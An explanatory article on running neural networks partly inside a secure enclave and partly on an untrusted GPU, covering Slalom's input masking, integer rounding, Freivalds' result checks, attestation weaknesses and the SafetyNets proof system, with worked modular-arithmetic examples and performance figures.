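# Splitting neural network computation between a secure enclave and an untrusted GPU

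## Why an enclave would give work to a GPU it does not trust

Split execution runs a neural network on two processors that are trusted to different degrees. Part of the work stays inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a CPU that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The heavy arithmetic goes to the same machine's ordinary graphics processor (GPU), which lacks this isolation. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) presented an early and influential design of this kind for image classifiers. Later researchers have adapted the idea to language models, and some have used it to hide the model as well as the data.

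Suppose a hospital rents a server to run a neural network on its medical scans. The server has a normal GPU and a CPU with a TEE. The company that owns the server controls its operating system, and its technicians can open the case. Encryption protects the scans on the network and on the server's disks. But an ordinary program has to decrypt the scans before it can compute on them, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy them.

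### What a TEE protects

The industry calls this remedy confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines it as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE) whose identity can be verified. Encrypting data in transit and in storage still leaves it exposed while it is in use.

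Most of the early split designs used Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects one program or part of one, called an enclave. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes how the CPU encrypts a region of memory and blocks every access to it from outside an enclave. This shuts out the operating system, devices on the system bus and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). The operating system still decides how much memory an enclave gets and when it runs, so the server's owner can deny an enclave memory or stop it, but cannot simply read its contents. Costan and Devadas also give an example with medical images, in which the enclave would hold the code that decrypts an image, processes it and encrypts the result, while the code that receives and stores the uploads would stay outside.

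The hospital also needs evidence that it is talking to a real enclave running the right program, which remote attestation provides. As the server's software loads the enclave, the CPU computes a cryptographic hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to genuine hardware. The hospital checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects, and agrees on an encryption key with the enclave in the same exchange. It sends scans only if both checks pass, so if the server's owner loads a different program, the hospital sends nothing. Because untrusted software loads the enclave, the initial contents are not secret, and confidential model weights have to arrive after attestation.

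Attestation identifies the software but does not show which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual protocol for secure connections. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's evidence while the client encrypted its data to a compromised server.

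A split design inherits every weakness of the TEE it relies on, including weaknesses in the hardware. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used about $159 of parts to build a device that sits on a server's memory bus and silently discards writes. After brief physical access once to install it, they could make a rogue virtual machine on an Intel server pass attestation as a legitimate one. A TEE can also leak information through side channels, such as its memory access patterns. Tramèr and Boneh considered these a minor concern for neural networks, since a standard network performs the same operations whatever the input. That argument is reasonable for attacks that watch a program's branches and memory accesses, but it doesn't cover other attacks.

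### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A newer kind of TEE protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Normally a hypervisor can read and write all the memory of the virtual machines it runs. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as an adversary and attests the entire virtual machine.

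*Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) points out that a confidential virtual machine contains far more code that the client must trust than an enclave does, and so more places for bugs. But developers typically have to redesign their applications substantially to use an enclave. Confidential virtual machines are more convenient and seem to be prevailing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel will drop SGX after its coming generation of server chips and concentrate on TDX, while supporting existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. Split execution does not depend on SGX, and recent designs already run on TDX.

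### The shortage of computing power

In 2018 there were three obstacles to running the whole network in the enclave without the GPU, and Tramèr and Boneh encountered all three on a desktop Intel processor.

SGX chips of that generation reserved at most 128 MB of memory for enclaves, but VGG16, a standard image classifier with 138 million weights, takes up about 550 MB. When an enclave needs more than the reserved memory, the system has to encrypt pages of the enclave's memory, move them out and later bring them back, which is very slow. Running several images through VGG16 in parallel gave no speed-up, presumably because each thread needed more memory, and the much smaller MobileNet gained less than a factor of 1.5 from four threads. The enclave therefore used a single thread. On MobileNet it classified 16 images a second, while an Nvidia Titan XP GPU classified 900, or 56 times as many.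 Matching that speed with more enclave processors would have taken far more energy, because the GPU drew less than three times the power and so used at most an eighteenth of the energy per image.

The memory limit has since almost disappeared on servers. According to Intel's *What Technology Change Enables 1 Terabyte (TB) Enclave Page Cache (EPC) Size*, the maximum before the third generation of its scalable Xeon processors was 256 MB. That generation raised it to 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB on a two-processor machine, though some later models offer less. The older encryption engine relied on a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes for detecting altered memory, which took up space on the chip and did not expand easily. Intel replaced that engine with a simpler encryption scheme, under which the processor can no longer distinguish current memory from stale memory. The device of De Meulemeester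 and colleagues exploits this gap.

A GPU has far more computing power than a CPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of around 1.2 trillion operations a second for a modern server CPU and over 145 trillion for an Nvidia H20 GPU, a ratio of about 120. The ratio for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, is only roughly eight to one. A CPU TEE is therefore at the greatest disadvantage on large matrix products, which use each number they fetch many times and so depend more on computing power than on bandwidth.

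A confidential GPU, which has its own isolation and attestation, would remove the reason for splitting. But *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues, notes that formal study of TEEs for GPUs and other accelerators began only in 2018, so anyone who wanted GPU speed that year had to use a GPU they could not trust.

### Three guarantees, and who needs them

Using an unprotected GPU exposes a client to several kinds of harm, and a design may prevent only some of them. Tramèr and Boneh set out definitions that are still useful.

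*Input privacy* means that the server learns nothing about the client's data. Formally, what the server observes while processing any two inputs must be computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no feasible computation can tell the two runs apart. Keeping the original scan or prompt inside the TEE does not achieve this, because the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, carry much of the same information. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that reconstructed prompts from a language model's unprotected activations with almost 80% accuracy.

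*Weight secrecy* similarly means that whoever controls the GPU learns nothing about the model's weights except details such as their approximate number.

*Integrity* means that the client accepts a wrong answer with a probability below some small chosen bound. The client may get no answer, since the TEE can abort when it detects cheating. Integrity is separate from secrecy, because a GPU's owner can compute every product correctly and still keep a copy of the data, or return wrong results computed from data they cannot read. Papers that call the GPU honest-but-curious assume that its owner tries to learn secrets but follows instructions, and so never returns wrong results on purpose.

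Which guarantee matters depends largely on who owns the model. Batan Arachchige and colleagues, for example, study a cloud service that runs its own language model for paying users. The users' prompts need protection, but hiding the weights from the GPU would achieve nothing because the service already has them. They do not check the GPU's results, on the grounds that a provider cares about its reputation. A user who suspects the provider of cutting corners would want an integrity guarantee too.

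The model may also run on a customer's machine. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes vendors whose models run on company premises, in cars and robots, or on phones. The customer owns the input and can look at it freely, but the vendor wants to keep the weights secret, because the model is worth millions of dollars and runs on hardware the vendor does not control. Integrity also matters, because someone who tampers with the GPU's results could get past a safety filter or degrade the service and damage the vendor's reputation.

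If the hospital rents the server owner's model, it is in the same position as the cloud user. If it brings its own confidential model, it needs to keep both the model and its data secret from the server. Slalom would not be enough for this, because it gives the GPU the unencrypted weights.

### Linear layers and the functions between them

A neural network alternates between linear and nonlinear operations. In a linear layer, the network multiplies its current list of numbers by a fixed matrix of weights. In the simplest type, the fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications. A convolution, the usual linear layer in image networks, slides a small grid of weights across the picture. It can also be computed as a matrix product by writing each overlapping patch of the picture as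 a row of numbers.

The network applies a non-linear function between its linear layers, often to each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without such functions, a stack of linear layers could be replaced by a single one.

A layer *f* is linear here if *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). If the enclave adds a random *r* to the input of such a layer, it can later subtract *f*(*r*) from the output to recover *f*(*x*). ReLU lacks this property. Applied to 3 and −5 separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum, −2, it gives 0. The enclave therefore can't use a simple subtraction to remove a random number that was added before ReLU.

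The operations that are hard to outsource, the non-linear functions, take little computation. They accounted for about 1.5% of the total when Tramèr and Boneh ran VGG16 on a single CPU thread. If the enclave did only that 1.5% and a GPU fifty times as fast did the rest, the network would run roughly 29 times as fast as in the enclave alone, not counting any time spent moving or protecting data.

Splitting is worthwhile only if hiding the input and checking the output together take the enclave less time than the multiplication it hands over. Tramèr and Boneh considered homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but rejected it because the enclave could compute the layer itself in less time. Hiding 4,096 inputs by adding a random number to each takes only 4,096 additions. The enclave and the GPU are also in the same machine, so they can exchange data at every layer,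 which adds up to over 50 MB for one image through VGG16. Exchanging that much data between a client and a distant server would be impractical.

### Hiding numbers with a one-time pad

Adding a random number can hide a value completely in some kinds of arithmetic, but not in ordinary arithmetic. Suppose an activation lies between 0 and 10 and the enclave adds a random number from the same range. If the GPU receives 20, both numbers must have been 10. Any sum near 0 or 20 reveals the activation at least approximately. A wider range of random numbers makes such leaks rarer but doesn't rule them out.

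Arithmetic modulo a prime *p* keeps only the remainder after division by *p*, so the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1 and then start again, like hours on a clock. Suppose *p* = 11 and the activation is (3, 7, 1). The enclave draws a secret random vector, called the mask, say (9, 6, 4), and adds it to the activation. The sums are 12, 13 and 5, which become (1, 2, 5) modulo 11, and the GPU receives only this result. To recover the activation, the enclave subtracts the mask. The first number is 1 − 9 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and the other two come back as 7 and 1.

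The vector (1, 2, 5) reveals nothing about the activation, even to an observer with unlimited computing power. An activation of (0, 0, 0) with the mask (1, 2, 5) would have produced the same vector, and so would (10, 10, 10) with the mask (2, 3, 6). Exactly one mask produces this vector for each of the 1,331 possible activations, and all masks are equally likely. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad because each mask must be used only once. If the enclave reused the mask (9, 6, 4) for a second activation, anyone who saw both masked vectors could subtract one from the other, which would cancel the mask and reveal the difference between the two activations.

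Real systems differ from the textbook version in a few ways. They generate masks from a short secret seed with a pseudorandom generator, so the secrecy holds against any feasible attack but not against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They need a much larger prime, because a true result larger than *p* would wrap around and come out wrong. Slalom uses 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million. Masking would work with a modulus that is not prime, but a prime allows division by any nonzero number, which simplifies the mathematics of checking results. Real systems must also convert the fractions that neural networks normally compute with into whole numbers, which can reduce accuracy.

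Linear layers work unchanged in this arithmetic, so the GPU can multiply a masked activation by the weights as if it were the real one. Slalom hides a layer's input this way, with the enclave subtracting the mask's contribution from the result.

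## Hiding a layer's input by adding a random mask

Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh, ICLR 2019) has two variants. In the first, the enclave checks the GPU's results, but the GPU has access to every activation. The second, private variant also masks the input of each linear layer. The enclave does part of the masking offline, before any client sends data, and the rest online, as each input arrives.

Take a layer whose input is a row of numbers *x* and whose weights form a matrix *W*, so that its output is *xW*. Offline, the enclave prepares every linear layer of the network in the same way:

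1. It draws a secret random mask *r*, with one number for each number in *x*.
2. It multiplies the mask by the weights. The product, *u* = *rW*, is the correction.
3. It encrypts the correction and stores it in the server's ordinary memory or on disk.

When an input arrives, the enclave and the GPU work through the network one layer at a time:

1. The enclave adds the mask and sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
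2. The GPU multiplies this by the weights and returns (*x* + *r*)*W*.
3. The enclave subtracts the correction. Since (*x* + *r*)*W* = *xW* + *rW*, this leaves *xW*, the layer's true output.
4. The enclave applies the non-linear function. The result is the input of the next linear layer, which has its own mask and correction.

After the last layer, the enclave encrypts the answer and sends it to the client.

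Computing *rW* takes the enclave as much work as computing *xW*, so the enclave saves time only in the online phase. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues point out in *Slalom at the Carnival* that the offline and online work together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the enclave and the GPU calculate modulo 11, where 0 to 5 stand for themselves and 6 to 10 stand for −5 to −1. The layer's input is *x* = (2, 1), and the rows of *W* are (1, −2) and (2, 1). The layer computes *xW*, so the first output should be 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the second should be 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3.

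Offline, the enclave draws the mask *r* = (5, 9) and multiplies it by the weights to get the correction *u*. The first number of *u* is 5 × 1 + 9 × 2 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11. The second is 5 × (−2) + 9 × 1 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The enclave stores *u* = (1, 10).

During the online phase, the enclave adds the mask to the input and sends (7, 10) to the GPU. The GPU computes 7 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11, and 7 × (−2) + 10 × 1 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. It returns (5, 7). The enclave subtracts (1, 10) and gets (4, −3), the correct output. If the non-linear function is ReLU, the next layer's input is (4, 0).

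The GPU has the weights, the masked input (7, 10) and the result (5, 7). The one-time pad hides the input completely. The result adds no information because the GPU calculated it from the weights and the masked input.

The correction must also stay secret. Anyone who knew *W* and saw (1, 10) could solve two equations for the two numbers in the mask and then subtract the mask from (7, 10). The enclave therefore encrypts its corrections before they leave its protected memory.

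### Turning fractions into whole numbers

Bruhns and colleagues note that masking gives perfect secrecy only in a finite field. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Because the set is finite, the enclave can choose every possible mask with equal probability, which is impossible with the real numbers. Arithmetic in a finite field is also exact. With ordinary floating-point numbers, adding a large mask to a small activation loses the activation's last digits, and subtracting the correction afterwards does not restore them. Batan Arachchige and colleagues use floating-point masks anyway, with a weaker privacy guarantee.

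Slalom converts a network's fractions to integers by multiplying each weight and activation by 2⁸ = 256 and rounding to the nearest whole number, which keeps eight binary digits after the point. For example, an activation of 0.7 becomes 179, and a weight of −0.3 becomes −77. Their product, −13,783, is scaled by 256 twice, so dividing it by 256 once returns it to the scale of an activation. The result rounds to −54, which stands for −54/256, or about −0.211, compared with the exact product of −0.21.

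The enclave does this division once for each output of a layer, and only after subtracting the correction. Rounding is not linear, so if the GPU rounded the masked result, the enclave could not remove the mask exactly. Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each output. Slalom multiplies the biases by 2¹⁶ to match the scale of the products.

Before the division, an output has 16 binary digits after the point. Slalom's prime, 2²⁴ − 3, leaves about eight more for the sign and the whole part, so outputs must stay between roughly −128 and 128 to avoid wrapping around. Tramèr and Boneh report that eight fractional digits kept all values within bounds in the networks they tested. Their published code apparently uses a smaller prime, 2²³ + 2²¹ + 7 (about 10.5 million). Batan Arachchige and colleagues adopted this prime from that code.

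Slalom stores whole numbers in floating-point format because Intel processors have much more efficient instructions for it. The prime lies just below 2²⁴ because a four-byte single-precision number can represent every whole number exactly only up to that limit. If the GPU worked on unmasked activations, single precision would be enough, because the activations are small and the results would stay under the limit.

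But a masked activation can be any number up to 16.8 million. Multiplying it by a weight of 0.5, which Slalom stores as 128, can give more than two billion. Single precision would round such products, and over a layer with thousands of inputs the errors could exceed the true result. The GPU therefore uses double precision, which takes eight bytes per number and represents integers exactly up to 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. It can add up millions of products of this size before it must take the remainder. Desktop graphics cards are much slower in double precision, so masking slows the GPU's part of the work too.

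### The effect on accuracy

The rounding reduces the accuracy of image classifiers only slightly. Tramèr and Boneh measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. VGG16's top prediction was correct for 71.0% of the images before rounding and 70.6% after. MobileNet went from 70.7% to 70.5%, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, from 76.9% to 76.4%. The share of images with the correct label among the network's top five predictions also fell by at most half a percentage point.

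The effect on a language model is harder to judge. Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom's masks and eight-bit rounding to small language models in a TDX virtual machine. They compared 100 answers, each 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long, with those of the original model on an ordinary GPU. None of the answers was identical to the original, and only 20% of the tokens matched.

The meaning seems to have changed much less. A separate model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning gave an average of 93%. In one example, when asked when the first railway station in Reading opened, both versions gave the correct date, 30 March 1840, but worded the rest of the answer differently. A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so when a rounding error changes one close choice, the text after it can change as well. This does not happen in an image classifier,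 which makes a single choice per image. The low token match therefore exaggerates the damage, but the similarity score does not measure whether the answers were still correct.

### Why the GPU learns nothing about the input

Tramèr and Boneh proved that whoever controls the GPU cannot distinguish a run on one input from a run on any other. Their proof compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which the masks are truly random.

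The real protocol replaces the imaginary protocol's truly random masks with the output of a pseudorandom generator that has a secret seed. If a feasible computation could tell the two protocols apart, it could also be used to distinguish the generator's output from true randomness. By definition, no feasible computation can do this when the generator is secure, so the GPU's owner cannot feasibly tell the protocols apart.

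In the imaginary protocol, each masked activation is a one-time pad encryption, so the messages to the GPU have exactly the same distribution for every input. Since the real protocol is indistinguishable from the imaginary one, real runs on two different inputs are also indistinguishable.

Masking keeps the inputs private even if the GPU returns wrong results. A wrong result would change the activations in later layers, but the enclave adds fresh masks to those too, so the GPU still receives only random-looking numbers.

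Masking does not stop the GPU from returning false results, though. If the GPU in the example had returned (6, 7) instead of (5, 7), the enclave would have recovered 5 instead of 4 as the first output, with no sign of an error. An attacker can shift an output this way by a chosen amount without knowing its value. Slalom detects such changes with Freivalds' check, a quick randomized test of a matrix product.

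Tramèr and Boneh also assume that the enclave is secure, so their proof does not cover side channels or attacks on the hardware. The proof covers only the client's data, since the GPU receives the actual weights. If the server's owner also owns the model, Slalom's clients learn only what the answers reveal about it.

### Traffic and stored corrections

Tramèr and Boneh list the total number of inputs and outputs of the linear layers in each network. At four bytes per number, one image requires the following traffic between the enclave and the GPU:

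| Network | Masked inputs to the GPU | Results from the GPU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 36 MB | 54 MB | 91 MB |
| MobileNet | 22 MB | 20 MB | 42 MB |
| MobileNet (fused) | 14 MB | 12 MB | 27 MB |
| ResNet-50 | 40 MB | 42 MB | 82 MB |

Tramèr and Boneh's figure for VGG16, over 50 MB, matches the size of the returned results alone. The fused MobileNet omits the non-linear function between certain pairs of convolutions, so the GPU can compute each pair as one linear operation. This reduces the number of linear layers from 28 to 15.

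A correction has one number for each output of its layer, so the corrections for one image take up as much space as the results from the GPU. For VGG16 that is 54 MB per image, compared with about 150 KB for the uncompressed image itself (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). The test machine had 8 GB of memory, which could hold corrections for at most about 150 images. A server that prepares for many requests needs a large memory or a fast solid-state disk, because the enclave has to load the corrections quickly during the online phase. The masks don't need to be stored, because the enclave can regenerate them from the seed.

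The enclave needs little memory when it uses masking. Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*, ran VGG16 with Slalom's masking in 39 MB of enclave memory. Masks and corrections temporarily took up 12 MB of that. Running the whole network in the enclave took 86 MB, even though they loaded the largest layers' weights only when needed.

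### How much faster it runs

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on an Intel Core i7-6700 with SGX and the Titan XP, and compared its throughput with that of running the whole network in the enclave. With privacy alone, VGG16 ran 13.0 times as fast and the fused MobileNet 5.0 times as fast. With integrity checks added, the speed-ups were 10.7 and 4.1. The unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so VGG16 with both guarantees ran at most at about a fifth of the unprotected GPU's speed.

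VGG16 gains more because it performs more multiplications for each number that the enclave has to mask. In a convolution with a three-by-three grid of weights and 512 output channels, each input number takes part in about 9 × 512 = 4,608 multiplications. MobileNet's designers kept the computation per layer small. Some of its convolutions process each channel separately, so each input number takes part in only about nine multiplications. Masking a number takes the same amount of work in either network, so the enclave saves far less by outsourcing MobileNet's layers.

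The comparison also favoured Slalom because VGG16's weights did not fit in the enclave's memory. When Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor outside SGX, the speed-ups with both guarantees were 8.1 for VGG16 and 3.9 for MobileNet. Most of the gain therefore does not come from the memory limit of early SGX chips.

They also tried ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. These networks contain blocks in which two parallel paths process the same input, and their outputs are added before the non-linear function is applied. The enclave runs the masking protocol on each path in turn. With privacy and integrity, the ResNets ran 4.4 to 9.0 times as fast as in the enclave alone. These tests were preliminary. The program carried out all the necessary operations but without properly constructed corrections, so the tests show how long private inference would take but not that it gives correct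 answers. Only the 50-layer network had been trained.

All these figures leave out the time for preparing corrections. The published code prepares them outside the enclave. Bruhns and colleagues found a comment in it that reads "This is obviously insecure", next to an explanation that the shortcut was for simplicity. The shortcut does not affect the proof or the online speeds, but anyone who used the code unchanged would expose the corrections and therefore the clients' data.

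Narra and colleagues later measured the private variant on different hardware, an Intel Xeon E-2174G and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, using Slalom's enclave software. VGG16 ran 10 times as fast as in the enclave alone, and the similar VGG19 ran 11 times as fast. These speedups are close to the original ones and, like them, exclude the time spent preparing corrections. Slalom was about 10 times slower than an unprotected GPU.

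The enclave's work takes most of the remaining time. For each layer, the enclave regenerates the mask, adds it, decrypts the correction and subtracts it, and each step reads and writes protected memory. Narra and colleagues found that masking or unmasking 6 MB of activations took about 4 milliseconds. In VGG16, masking and unmasking took about 62 milliseconds per image and dominated the running time.

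In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, the GPU accounted for at most 10% of the total time. They estimated the average power of the enclave and GPU together at 35.5 watts, compared with 30 watts for the enclave alone, so VGG16 with both guarantees used roughly a ninth of the energy per image that it used in the enclave alone. A faster GPU would help little, because throughput would rise by at most about 11% even if the multiplications took no time.

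## Checking the GPU's answers

A server's owner can gain from returning wrong results, even if it can't read the client's data. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) describes a lazy provider that might run a simpler, less accurate network than the one it advertises because that costs less. It also describes an attacker who has broken into the server and might alter particular results, for example so that a face recognition system admits the wrong person. For models that run on a customer's device, *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hacker who tampers with a self-driving car's obstacle detector.

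Some evidence suggests that providers substitute models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers of access to well-known language models. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Such tests are probabilistic and cannot prove which model produced an answer, but several results are consistent with a different model from the one being sold.

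To catch wrong results without repeating the GPU's work, the enclave needs a check that costs much less than the multiplication itself.

### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a suitable check in 1977. Suppose the GPU returns a matrix *C* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. The enclave does the following:

1. It draws a random vector *s* of *n* numbers, each chosen uniformly from a set *S* within the finite field.
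2. It computes *Bs* and multiplies the result by *A*, which gives *A*(*Bs*).
3. It computes *Cs* and accepts *C* only if *Cs* = *A*(*Bs*).

Multiplying an *n* × *n* matrix by a vector takes *n*² multiplications, so the check, which does this three times, takes 3*n*². The schoolbook method of multiplying two such matrices takes *n*³. For *n* = 2,048, the check takes 12.6 million multiplications and the matrix product takes 8.6 billion.

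A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with a probability of at most 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of elements in *S*. To prove this bound, let *D* = *C* − *AB* be the error. The check accepts only if *Ds* = 0. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The *i*-th number in *Ds* is *d* × *s<sub>j</sub>* plus terms that depend only on the other entries of *s*. Whatever those terms add up to, exactly one value of *s<sub>j</sub>* makes the total zero, because division by *d* has a single answer in a finite field. The enclave draws that value with a probability of at most 1/|*S*|. A wrong product therefore passes *k* independent checks with a probability of at most 1/|*S*|*ᵏ*.

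In the earlier masking example, the arithmetic is modulo 11 and the rows of *W* are (1, −2) and (2, 1). Suppose the enclave sends the GPU two inputs for the same layer, (2, 1) and (1, 3). The correct outputs are (4, 8) and (7, 1), where 8 stands for −3, but the GPU returns (5, 8) and (7, 1).

The enclave draws *s* = (2, 5). Multiplying *W* by *s* gives 1 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −8 and 2 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 9, so *Ws* is (3, 9) modulo 11. The first input multiplied by *Ws* is 2 × 3 + 1 × 9 = 15, or 4 modulo 11. The GPU's first output multiplied by *s* is 5 × 2 + 8 × 5 = 50, or 6 modulo 11. The two numbers differ, so the enclave rejects the result. This error would have passed only if the first number in *s* had been 0, which has a 1 in 11 chance of happening.

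In practice the check saves less time than you would expect from the number of multiplications. Tramèr and Boneh found that checking a product of matrices with up to 2,048 rows in an SGX enclave was four to eight times as fast as computing it. They ran the check at least twice, and memory speed limits each check because multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each matrix entry only once. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports a similar problem on other chips. With small matrices, ten checks run one vector at a time took at least twice as long as the original multiplication. Combining the ten vectors into one matrix made the checks six to seven times as fast on an Nvidia H100 GPU, with the same number of operations.

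### Preparing the check in advance

The basic check doesn't help when a fully connected layer processes a single input, because the enclave would have to multiply the whole weight matrix by *s*. *Maverick* (2026) points out that checking the product of a matrix and one vector this way takes about as much work as computing it.

Slalom can solve this because the weights stay the same during inference. The enclave draws *s* and computes *Ws* once, before any input arrives. When the GPU returns *y* for an input *x*, the enclave multiplies *y* by *s* and *x* by *Ws*, entry by entry, and compares the two sums. This takes |*x*| + |*y*| multiplications, where |*x*| and |*y*| are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For a layer with 4,096 of each, the enclave does 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

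Another option is to check a large batch of inputs together, so that the weights are multiplied by a random vector only once per batch. Tramèr and Boneh found this worthwhile on an ordinary processor, but the batches took too much memory for an SGX enclave of that time.

The stored vectors also replace the weights in the enclave's memory. VGG16's weights take up about 550 MB. If all layers share the same *s*, the enclave stores only one number for each input of each linear layer. That is 9.1 million numbers, which take up 36 MB for a single check. Slalom checks each layer twice, and a second set of vectors would bring the total to about 73 MB. The saving depends on the network. MobileNet has 4.2 million weights but 5.5 million layer inputs, so its stored vectors take up more space than the weights.

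If the GPU substitutes a smaller network, its results will not match the vectors the enclave computed from the real weights. But the server's owner could cheat earlier by loading the smaller network into the enclave. In Tramèr and Boneh's protocol for a server that owns the model, the enclave therefore sends each answer with a commitment, a short cryptographic value that ties the server to one set of weights. Clients can use it to confirm that they all get answers from the same model.

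Checking and masking work together without difficulty. The enclave first subtracts the correction, and then checks the recovered output against the unmasked input.

### The chance that a wrong answer passes

Slalom draws each number in *s* from the integers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, just over a million values. It checks every layer twice with independent vectors, so a wrong result passes with probability below 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Cryptographers call this 40 bits of soundness. The network's final answer can be wrong only if a wrong result passes in at least one layer. In a network with 50 layers, the probability of this is therefore below 50/2⁴⁰, or about one in 22 billion.

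This bound applies to every error, including any that an attacker chooses. More computing power would help the attacker only if it let them break the pseudorandom generator that produces *s*.

A single check could not reach 40 bits, because Slalom's finite field has only about 2²⁴ elements. The enclave draws *s* from a smaller range than the whole field to make the arithmetic faster. A number below 2²⁴ multiplied by one of at most 2¹⁹ stays below 2⁴³, so the enclave can add up about a thousand such products within double precision's limit of 2⁵³ before it has to take a remainder.

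### Why the random vector must stay secret

Anyone who knows *s* can construct errors the check will miss. In the example, *s* is (2, 5). Adding (3, 1) to an output changes its product with *s* by 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. The GPU could therefore return (7, 9) instead of (4, 8), and the enclave would accept it. Slalom uses the same secret vectors for many inputs, so a single leak would let the server's owner falsify every later answer. Chen and colleagues note that side channels, which mainly threaten confidentiality, can also undermine integrity when they expose such a secret.

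The enclave can safely reuse *s* while *s* remains secret. An attacker learns from a rejected result only that one particular error did not pass. After *N* attempts, the probability that at least one has passed is at most *N* times that of a single attempt. Even with a million attempts on one layer, the probability that any would pass is less than one in a million, and each failure would alert the enclave.

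If the trusted side draws a fresh random vector for every check, it doesn't have to keep each vector secret for as long. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), the trusted side locks in the GPU's answer before drawing the vector, so learning the vector afterwards does not help an attacker. But the trusted side cannot compute *Ws* in advance, so it loses the saving that lets Slalom check a single input with so little computation.

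### How much faster Slalom runs with checks alone

With integrity checks but no masking, VGG16 ran up to 20.3 times as fast as in the enclave alone. The ResNets ran 6.6 to 14.4 times as fast, and MobileNet ran 3.6 times as fast in its standard form and 6.4 times as fast in its fused form. VGG16's speedup was much smaller without the stored vectors, because the enclave had to load all the weights to check the results.

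Masking takes more time than checking. With checks only, Slalom runs VGG16 in about 5% of the time that the enclave alone takes. The figure is about 8% with masking only and 9% with both.

Checks alone brought similar or larger gains on the same processor outside SGX, up to 19.5 times for VGG16 and 8.9 times for MobileNet.

As with masking, networks that do little computation per layer gain least, because the enclave's work depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. Two checks take two multiplications per input and two per output. In MobileNet's channel-by-channel convolutions, a layer with as many outputs as inputs therefore requires four multiplications per input instead of about nine, which saves just over half the work. The fused MobileNet does better than the standard one because the enclave can check two convolutions as a single linear operation.

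The ResNets follow a similar pattern. The 18- and 34-layer versions mainly use three-by-three convolutions, and checking saves more on these than on the one-by-one convolutions that dominate the deeper versions. But adding layers usually increased the speed-up. The extra layers are mostly towards the end of the network, which has the most channels.

### SafetyNets, a proof without trusted hardware

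The year before Slalom, SafetyNets offered a way to check a neural network's results without an enclave. The client knows the weights, and the server sends a mathematical proof along with the result. The proof is interactive, meaning the client asks random questions that the server must answer consistently.

SafetyNets relies on the sum-check protocol, in which the server claims that a polynomial in several variables, summed over every combination of zeros and ones, gives a certain total. In each round, the server sends a polynomial in one of the variables, and the client checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. The client then evaluates the polynomial at a random point, and the result becomes the claimed total for the next round. After the last round, only one value is left, which the client can check itself. SafetyNets uses this protocol to turn a claim about a layer's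 output into a claim about its input, and works backwards through the network until it reaches the client's own data.

The network may contain only additions and multiplications, except in its last layer. SafetyNets therefore replaces ReLU with squaring and cannot handle layers that take the maximum of a group of numbers, which many image networks use. Ghodsi and colleagues tested small networks of three and four layers that recognise digits and speech. For the speech network, the client checked the result 8 to 82 times as fast as it could have run the network, depending on how many inputs it checked together. The proof added 5% to the server's time and took less than 8 KB of communication. The probability of accepting a wrong result was below 1/2³⁰.

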